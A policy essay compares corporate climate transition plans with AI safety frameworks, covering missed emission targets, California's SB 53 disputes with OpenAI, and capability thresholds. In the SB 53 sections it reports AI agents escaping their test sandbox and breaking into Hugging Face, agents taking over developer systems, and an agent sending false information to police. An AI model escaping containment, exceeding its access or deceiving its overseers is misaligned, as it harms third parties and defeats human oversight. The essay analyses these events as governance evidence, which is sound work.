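Raters disagree on how many companies have a plan. Net Zero Tracker puts the share at 78% and CDP at 32%. EFRAG found that 69% of companies reporting under the EU's standards disclosed a plan for 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, according to *Climate Transition Plan Disclosure Rises to 69% Among EU Companies* (Carrilho, 2026). But a November 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY found that only a small group of leading businesses had one, according to *'Decarbonisation activity is widespread'* (BusinessGreen, 2026).

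Part of the gap comes from which companies are counted. Net Zero Tracker's percentages leave out companies with no net-zero target, which are presumably the least likely to have a plan. Its 11% is about 137 companies, or 7% of the 1,957 it follows. CDP depends on companies choosing to answer. The TPI Centre picks the companies itself and uses only public information, and LSE points out that companies cannot opt out.

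An all-or-nothing test also gets harder with each added criterion. If a company has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, and the criteria are independent, it has a 48% chance of meeting all of seven criteria but only a 9% chance of meeting all of 23. Real criteria are correlated, because a company that takes climate seriously tends to do well on many of them, so the true gap is smaller. Still, a rater can produce almost any pass rate by changing the number of criteria. CDP itself gave its top environmental score to 6% of the companies it assessed in 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026). Its report on 10,397 companies puts 15% in a leading group, according to Altiorem's *Corporate Health Check 2026* (2026).

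Finally, some tests reward disclosure, while others judge the content of what a company discloses. Carbon Market Watch's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) grades the two separately, as transparency and integrity. If Varden Steel described in full detail how it would cut its emissions by 1% by 2050, it would deserve a high mark for transparency and a very low one for integrity.

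The raters would also disagree about Varden's better plan, to halve its scope 1 emissions by 2035. CDP would probably count it as a plan. Net Zero Tracker would leave it out of both percentages because Varden has no net-zero target. The plan would have difficulty meeting Level 5 for the same reason, although the electric furnaces are a defined action with a price.

So none of these figures can be used as the share of corporate climate plans that are credible. The raters agree much more closely about financial planning. Only 17% of CDP's respondents gave adequate information on it in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. According to the TPI Centre's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (2025), 2% of companies had disclosed plans to align their capital spending with their long-term climate goals. If Varden promises electric furnaces but its five-year budget pays only for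 repairs to the coal-fired ones, the budget is the better guide to what it will do. Article 22 would have required companies to explain and quantify the funding for their plans, so it would at least have filled the most common gap.

### What happened to targets that expired in 2020

Nobody can yet check whether Varden will meet a 2035 target. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) avoided this problem by using CDP data to study 1,041 companies with an emissions target that ended in 2020. It included only targets that had lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

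- 633 companies (61%) reported that they had met their targets.
- 88 (8.5%) had missed one.
- 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning the target without disclosing the outcome.

The Finnish airline Finnair is in the last group. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 (Columbia News Service, *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025).

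A vanished target is not always a failure, because some companies replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. On average, these companies cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for companies whose vanished target was a limit on total tonnes of emissions, and 63% of those would have missed it. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the companies in the group dropped their targets in 2020.

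Companies faced little penalty for missing their targets. The media reported the failures of only three of the 88 companies that missed a target, and all three had admitted it in their own sustainability reports. Share prices did not react significantly, shareholders did not file significantly more environmental proposals, and environmental ratings did not fall. Yet companies' environmental ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets.

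Publicity may have affected two of the three companies covered in the press. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected around the time of the articles about their failures, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases prove very little, and share prices move for many reasons. If publicity does have this effect, it perversely leaves companies that admit a failure worse off than those that say nothing.

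Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often, because more of them quietly dropped targets. They suggest that these companies are under more pressure and would rather drop a target than miss it openly. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere exaggerate their successes. This is a simple comparison between countries that differ in many other ways, so it does not show that disclosure laws cause companies to drop targets.

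All the results depend on what companies told CDP. The sample also leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP, so it may undercount abandoned targets. Companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than other CDP respondents, so the average company might have done worse.

Companies are still changing their targets quietly. Net Zero Tracker examined the world's 50 largest listed companies in 2026 and found that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had narrowed the range of emissions their targets covered or reworded a commitment as an aspiration. Article 22 would have made quiet changes harder by requiring companies to report every year on progress towards their targets. Varden could still have replaced its 2035 target in one of these updates, but the change would have been public.

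### The difference-in-differences method

Suppose a country requires its steelmakers to write climate plans, and their emissions fall by a fifth over five years. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because scrap got cheaper or demand for steel fell. Researchers estimate how much by comparing the steelmakers with similar companies that the law does not cover.

| | Average emissions before | Average emissions after | Change |
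|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmakers under the law | 10 million tonnes | 8 million tonnes | −20% |
| Steelmakers in a neighbouring country | 5 million tonnes | 4.5 million tonnes | −10% |

The difference between the two changes is 10 percentage points, which is the method's estimate of the law's effect. This is why economists call the method difference-in-differences. It allows the two groups to start at different levels. Someone who looked only at the "after" column would see that steelmakers under the law emit almost twice as much as the others, and might conclude that the law had failed.

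The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the law, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in the years before the law. The choice of comparison group matters because some industries change much faster than others. Between 2020 and 2023, the average car or electricity company cut its emissions intensity at nearly five times the rate of the average cement or steel company, according to the TPI Centre. A study that compared steelmakers under a plan law with carmakers outside it would therefore make almost any law look ineffective.

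### Voluntary net-zero targets

Voluntary promises are harder to study than legal duties because the companies that make them differ from the rest. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, found that within a sector, a company one level higher on the TPI scale was about six percentage points more likely to set a net-zero target the next year. If such companies later cut their emissions, the cause may be good management rather than the target.

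Dietz and Hastreiter therefore matched each company that set a target with one of similar size, emissions, management quality, region and sector that had not yet done so. They compared how emissions changed across the 906 matched companies. Emissions generally fell a little more after a company set a target, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut from none. Companies also improved some of their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced the target.

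This does not prove that targets do nothing. The main emissions data end in 2023, while most of the targets date from after 2019, and a company like Varden needs longer than that to replace a furnace. Companies may also reasonably wait for technology to get cheaper before spending on a goal for 2050. But the data give little support to the hope that distant targets will quickly change behaviour.

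### State laws that require pollution planning

The best evidence on mandatory planning comes from American factories. Some states, including Massachusetts, require factories to plan how they will prevent pollution, a form of management-based regulation. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemicals that factories release, to compare factories under these programmes with factories outside them.

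Plants subject to the planning laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards. This supports the theory, because planning should help a plant find changes in its own processes. State pollution prevention programmes more broadly, including voluntary ones, seem to have reduced the average plant's annual releases by 11–15%.

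The main weakness is that plants report their own releases. A planning law might lead a plant to count more carefully, which would raise its reported releases, or encourage it to report less. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can similarly raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. States that pass planning laws may also differ from other states, such as by having stronger environmental agencies.

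Bennear's comparison is especially useful because plants covered by the federal register report their releases publicly whether or not their state requires a plan, so publishing release figures cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups. Publishing the plans cannot explain it in Massachusetts either, because plans there are confidential. The most likely explanation is the planning itself, perhaps helped by the technical advice that some states offer.

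### Carbon reporting in Britain

A British rule in force since 2013 provides nearly the opposite test. It requires listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to plan any cuts. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with others in Europe. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. For Varden, 8% would be 0.8 million tonnes, about a sixth of the cut it promises by 2035.

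Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and estimated a fall of about 16%. The two results are weaker confirmation of each other than results from two countries would be, because anything else that changed in Britain around 2013 could have distorted both. The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. In a 2020 version of their study, Downar and colleagues had estimated a fall of 14–18%. It seems fairly safe to conclude that emissions fell, but it is unclear whether the law cut them by a twelfth or a sixth.

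Another version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the cuts to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. Share prices did better than expected at companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry, and worse at those with high emissions. Investors reacted to these disclosures but not to missed targets, perhaps because the British law gave them a standard figure for every company in the same kind of document. To discover that a company had missed a 2020 target, they would have had to remember the target and search for the result.

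If that is right, a duty to publish works best when it produces numbers that outsiders can compare. Transition plans mostly don't, because each company chooses its own base year, coverage and deadline. This is also one reason professional raters need days to read a single plan. Results for published emissions figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for published plans.

### Article 22 and rare disasters

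No study can measure the effect of Article 22, because it never applied to any company. The American and British results cover two parts of it separately, writing a plan and publishing data. They do not cover a duty to carry out a plan or a review of whether it is adequate, the parts of the EU law that met the most resistance.

Applying these results to AI is a larger step, and none of the studies includes it. Factories release toxic chemicals every year, so a researcher can compare thousands of measurements from before and after a law. Suppose instead that five AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and that requiring risk plans halves that chance. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 61% without the requirement and 78% with it. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore the most likely outcome either way, and it would be very weak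 evidence about whether the requirement had worked.

A comparison group would also be hard to find, because the leading American developers are mostly subject to the same laws, and Chinese developers differ from them in many other ways.

Planning may also achieve less for catastrophic AI risk than it did for toxic waste. A factory that releases less of a chemical often buys less of it, so planning can uncover savings for the owner. But when Halvard AI spends $2 million on another 200 hours of testing, most of the benefit goes to other people. Security may be an exception, because preventing theft of a model also protects Halvard's most valuable property. A duty only to plan might therefore improve Halvard's security without increasing its testing.

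Researchers could still measure precautions, such as hours of testing or the number of security staff. They could learn fairly quickly whether a law increases these, but not how much an extra hour of testing reduces the chance of a disaster. Incident reports are a less reliable measure. If Halvard reported two incidents in the year before a law and ten in the year after, its models might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have started recording more of the incidents that occurred.

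## The compliance record of AI safety frameworks

Outsiders can check whether AI developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks, though nobody can yet measure whether the frameworks prevent catastrophes. The first framework dates from September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller firms such as Cohere and Magic. The promises were voluntary until 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began to require the largest developers to write a framework and follow it.

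By early December, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. A watchdog had twice accused OpenAI of breaking it, and California had sued the company over a security incident. There were no reports of a penalty under the law.

### Scoring the law

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 on ten principles for governing AI, using a four-level scale. The law did not reach the top level on any of them.

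| Rating | Principles | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Security, transparency, cooperation | Compulsory red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses |
| Vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability | A power to block releases, independent audits, a dedicated regulator |
| Absent | Data stewardship, explainability | Rules on training data, a duty to explain how models reach their outputs |

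Stanford Law School concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

A zero for data stewardship is a weak criticism of a law on catastrophic risk, because the origin of training data has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The scores also apply to the statute rather than to developers' own commitments, and a developer can promise far more than the statute requires.

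The low mark for accountability is more serious. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far that has been about right. Both complaints against OpenAI came from the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that compared the company's published documents with each other.

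### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect warning that the model might help someone do significant damage.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without them.

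OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had said the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, but acknowledged that it has no definitive test.

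Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's judgment but doesn't refute it, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy the framework's writers had in mind.

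OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because it explained the condition only when it released the first model for which the condition mattered. Since SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks without approval, OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

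The case shows how ambiguity weakens a duty to follow a plan. Suppose Halvard AI promises 500 hours of testing for every "high-risk model". One of its models scores as high-risk just as a rival is about to launch, and Halvard says it meant only high-risk models that can also work alone for a week. Halvard wrote the promise, interprets it, and runs the only tests that could show whether the model meets this condition, so it can interpret the promise more loosely when testing would be expensive.

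A regulator could limit this by ruling on what such phrases mean, but California has no regulator with that power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators cut the Attorney General's rulemaking power from the final bill. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can therefore settle a disputed phrase only by going to court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was still building a programme to hold AI companies to account.

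### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control (the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model). For each risk except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing danger.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not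 assess loss of control.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. The company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The text of the newer framework is looser than Forlini's description of it as a commitment to give each new model a tier in every category. The table quotes the relevant wording and lists arguments each side could draw from it.

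| Wording in the framework | For the Midas Project | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | Tiers are the stated method | OpenAI decides what is practicable |
| "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | An estimate should exist for each new model | An estimate need not take the form of a tier |
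| Assessment results "are documented" in a model report, and OpenAI publishes "details" at launch | SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the results | A summary can leave out the tier |
| Most loss of control tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially" | Exploratory tiers are still part of the framework | The tiers may not be ready to use |

The framework contains no express promise to publish a tier for every model. The complaint depends on combining several sentences from the framework with the statute, so it is weaker than the headline suggests.

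It is also stronger for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, readers probably learn much the same from Astra's "critical" rating as they would from Tier 3, because both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks without human help. OpenAI had no tiers to assign for manipulation. Manipulation is also outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy the EU's code as well.

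Loss of control is the hardest omission for OpenAI to explain, because the company wrote that it currently estimates this risk, yet Forlini found no section on it in the reports published with the models. If OpenAI made an estimate and left it out, it may have failed to publish something the law requires. If it made no estimate, it may have failed to follow its own framework. Only the company's internal records would show which happened. Even with those records, one violation for each of the three releases would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

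OpenAI writes that it uses the Preparedness Framework, the older of its two documents, partly for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the newer document counts under SB 53, OpenAI could abandon a stricter promise in the older one without breaching its duty to comply. Varden Steel could similarly put a vague target in its statutory climate plan and a precise one in a brochure. However, OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

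Coglianese and Lazer's model implies that developers will promise less once their promises become binding. OpenAI's second document only partly supports this. Its language is more cautious, but it covers two risks, loss of control and manipulation, that the older framework apparently does not assess. One company's documents can't show whether the law caused either change.

### An incident outside the law's definitions

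In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

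This may be because three of the statute's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in at a software company can be very serious without causing any of these.

The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape from a test environment is similar but doesn't necessarily qualify, because a model can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone. The state would also have had to establish that the escape had increased catastrophic risk.

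OpenAI's duty to follow its framework may have covered more of the incident than its duty to report did. In the framework, published two months earlier, OpenAI wrote that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (run in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections) and that its environments are "continuously monitored". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

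If the state proves those facts, it could argue that OpenAI did not follow its own framework. OpenAI could answer that it promised to have these controls, not that they would work every time. SB 53 does not limit the duty to follow a framework to best efforts, but that hardly helps the state if OpenAI promised only an effort. For example, "we monitor our environments" is much easier to satisfy than "no test model will reach the internet".

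### The changes OpenAI requested

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

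OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would remove the requirement of a death or an injury, and it would clearly cover the July break-in. But the definition is rather closely tailored to that incident. It would leave out an agent that took over its developer's own systems, which the Attorney General alleges also happened at OpenAI. It would probably also leave out an agent that sent false information to the police, as Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges an AI agent did in Philadelphia.

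The request also did not address the problem in the Midas Project's complaints, that a developer can dispute what its own framework means. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have introduced compulsory audits, a regulatory board and a power to prohibit some releases, according to Stanford Law School. An auditor might have noticed weak monitoring before July, but OpenAI still might not have fixed it in time.

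### The state's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

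California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. The state wants a court order, civil penalties and measures to end the alleged public nuisance. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

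SB 53 may still matter, because plaintiffs can base claims under the unfair competition law on breaches of other statutes. OpenAI's promises could also matter without SB 53, because a company that assures the public it tests models under strict control, and then doesn't, may have misled people even if the assurance wasn't in a statutory framework.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups used the same law in November to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can do that. They allege that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm from their technology. SB 53 does not regulate whether a company's plan is adequate, so the groups have to rely on general law, much as Milieudefensie did against Shell. (This comparison is an inference and does not come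 from the complaint.) If they win, the judge will have the same difficulty the Dutch judges had in deciding exactly what to order.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 incident reports go to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, so this figure did not come through the law's reporting channel. The state also says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

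### The case for SB 53 as a source of evidence

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 on grounds other than compliance. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by making developers, who have most of the expertise, choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what the companies say. Later laws can then draw on what the state has learned.

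On this view, a vague framework is disappointing but useful. The February dispute showed that OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, which anyone drafting a stricter rule would need to know. The July incident exposed the gap in the reporting rules, and a developer asked for amendments within eight months of the law taking effect. A detailed safety standard written in 2025 might well have missed the same risk and been harder to correct.

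The argument also makes some breaches more serious. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, a missing estimate of loss-of-control risk is more than a paperwork fault, because lawmakers wanted that kind of evidence. Some of the best evidence so far came from OpenAI's own disclosure of the July incident and the state's investigation, neither of which depended on SB 53.

Ziosi accepts that the law needs more work. California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents. It also needs to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The level of detail is directly relevant to the Midas Project's complaints, because developers would have much less room to reinterpret a promise later if California expected them to define terms such as "high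 risk" and name the test for each condition.

Several contributors to the report have a stake in the approach it defends. Singer also helped write the 2025 California report that introduced "trust but verify". One member of the writing group now works at the state office that receives incident reports, another is now at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. They know the law unusually well, but others would be more likely to criticize it.

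### What eleven months of enforcement can show

The Midas Project, a watchdog, made both complaints, and both concern OpenAI. They do not show that OpenAI is the least compliant developer, because it releases models often, gets more attention than most of its rivals, and has published commitments specific enough to check. The Midas Project would have had little basis for a complaint against a company that promised only "appropriate testing."

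The complaints also cover only breaches that outsiders can see. Anyone can notice that a published report has no section on loss of control, but outsiders could not tell that Halvard had done 300 hours of testing when it reported 500 unless an employee spoke up. If outsiders notice one breach a year, developers may have committed two or ten, so the number of complaints is not a measure of how many breaches occurred.

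The Attorney General's silence on the complaints is equally hard to interpret. His office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so it may have cleared OpenAI, may still be gathering documents, or may have decided that a penalty of a few million dollars was not worth a lawsuit. The November suit shows that the state is willing to sue a leading developer when agents under its control break into another company, but the state has not yet shown that it will sue a developer merely for departing from its plan.

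The first year provides better evidence about the law's wording than about its effect on companies' conduct. One incident was enough to expose a gap in the definitions, but detecting a change in how carefully companies test would take several years of comparable records. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of those records. If auditors find many breaches that no watchdog had noticed, the parts of California's record with no reported breaches will look much less reassuring.

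## Emission targets compared with capability thresholds

A climate plan usually has a trajectory target, which is a commitment to reach set emission levels by set dates. An AI safety framework consists mostly of conditional commitments to put stated safeguards in place before proceeding if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability.

The difference between emission targets and capability thresholds affects how soon outsiders can notice that a company is failing, and how much of a climate plan lawmakers could copy for AI. The company frameworks do not discuss climate plans, so this comparison is an inference.

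### Checking a trajectory target

Suppose a company emitted 100 units in 2019 and must cut that by 45% by 2030, as a Dutch court once ordered Shell to do. Getting to 55 in equal steps over 11 years means cutting about 4.1 units a year, so the company should be emitting about 75 units in 2025.

If a company reports emissions of 90 units in 2025, five years before its deadline, anyone can see that it is behind. It would have to cut 7 units a year to reach 55 on time, and an investor or a regulator can ask how it intends to do that.

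Emissions in the years before the target also affect the climate, because carbon dioxide accumulates. A company that follows the straight line emits about 850 units in total between 2019 and 2030. One that stays at 100 until 2029 and then drops to 55 also meets the 2030 target, but emits about 1,080.

A straight-line path for cutting emissions suits some companies badly. Varden Steel's emissions will fall by 2.5 million tonnes each time it closes a blast furnace, so it could be well above the line one year and still be on schedule. Whether Varden has ordered its electric furnaces is better early evidence of its progress. But the emissions figures will eventually reveal a failure, even if they are slightly wrong. If Varden undercounts by 10% every year, its total is too low but the percentage change is correct.

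### Checking a conditional commitment

Halvard AI promises that if tests show a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it will not deploy the model until it has installed filters that experts have failed to break. Until a model reaches this threshold, the promise doesn't require Halvard to do anything, and there is no interim figure to compare with a planned path, as there is for an emission target.

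If the tests find capability C and Halvard deploys without S, it has broken its promise, and outsiders can see this if it publishes the results. If the model has C but the tests miss it, Halvard also deploys without S, but its safety report looks the same as one for a harmless model. Halvard has technically kept its promise, because the tests did not show C. If the promise had instead said "if a model has capability C", Halvard would be in breach without knowing it, and the public would be in the same danger.

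Even a low error rate makes a miss likely over many threshold crossings. If tests miss 10% of crossings, the chance that they miss at least one of ten independent crossings is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Five companies crossing two thresholds each would produce ten crossings.

| Share of crossings that tests miss | Chance of at least one miss in ten crossings |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
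| 20% | 89% |

Misses may not be independent, because companies use similar tests that may fail in the same way. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the tests miss all ten crossings and a 90% chance that they miss none. A second test helps a lot if it works differently from the first. If two independent tests each miss 10% of crossings, they will both miss the same crossing only 1% of the time.

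A common reason tests miss a capability is that testers do not get the model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as "best-of-N", which lets a model try several times and counts its best attempt, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will usually fail a test that allows one try, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An attacker can also keep trying, provided they can tell which attempt worked.

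Developers can reduce the danger by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. A short Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. Under this approach, an unclear test result leads to more safeguards. However, some harmless models get expensive safeguards or come out late, and the approach doesn't catch test results that are clear but wrong.

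### Thresholds in current company frameworks

The British government described this structure in 2023 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which also called for developers to be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It adds tests designed to give early warning before a model reaches one.

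Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version dated 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
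- AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI research itself.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development shows how hard it is to define a capability threshold. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate would turn a ninefold improvement in a year into an 81-fold one.

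Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, if progress would have slowed by half without AI's help but AI keeps it steady, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, however much work AI was doing.

Anthropic had also found an earlier version of the threshold hard to apply. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Varden's target avoids this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide will be the same amount in 2035 as it was when Varden made the promise.

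### Anthropic's safety roadmap

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the February 2026 rewrite, partly because rivals might not make the same one. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry.

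The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is much closer to a transition plan. It sets dated goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering any changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. Article 22 would have required a progress report only once a year.

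By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These are real milestones, but they are more like Varden commissioning a furnace study than closing a furnace. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be more informative.

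The policy does not prevent the company from weakening a goal. The company says only that it will "strive to avoid" doing so simply because it cannot reach the goal.

Commentators disagree about whether this was a good exchange. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow, but says the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

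GovAI's argument is reasonable if Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise under pressure anyway. But the old promise gave outsiders a clear limit, and a company that exceeded it would have had to explain why. A roadmap shows earlier whether safeguards are on schedule, but it is weaker when a company has to decide whether to stop. Because the two serve different purposes, Anthropic could have added the roadmap and kept the promise.

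### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at that threshold, and this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

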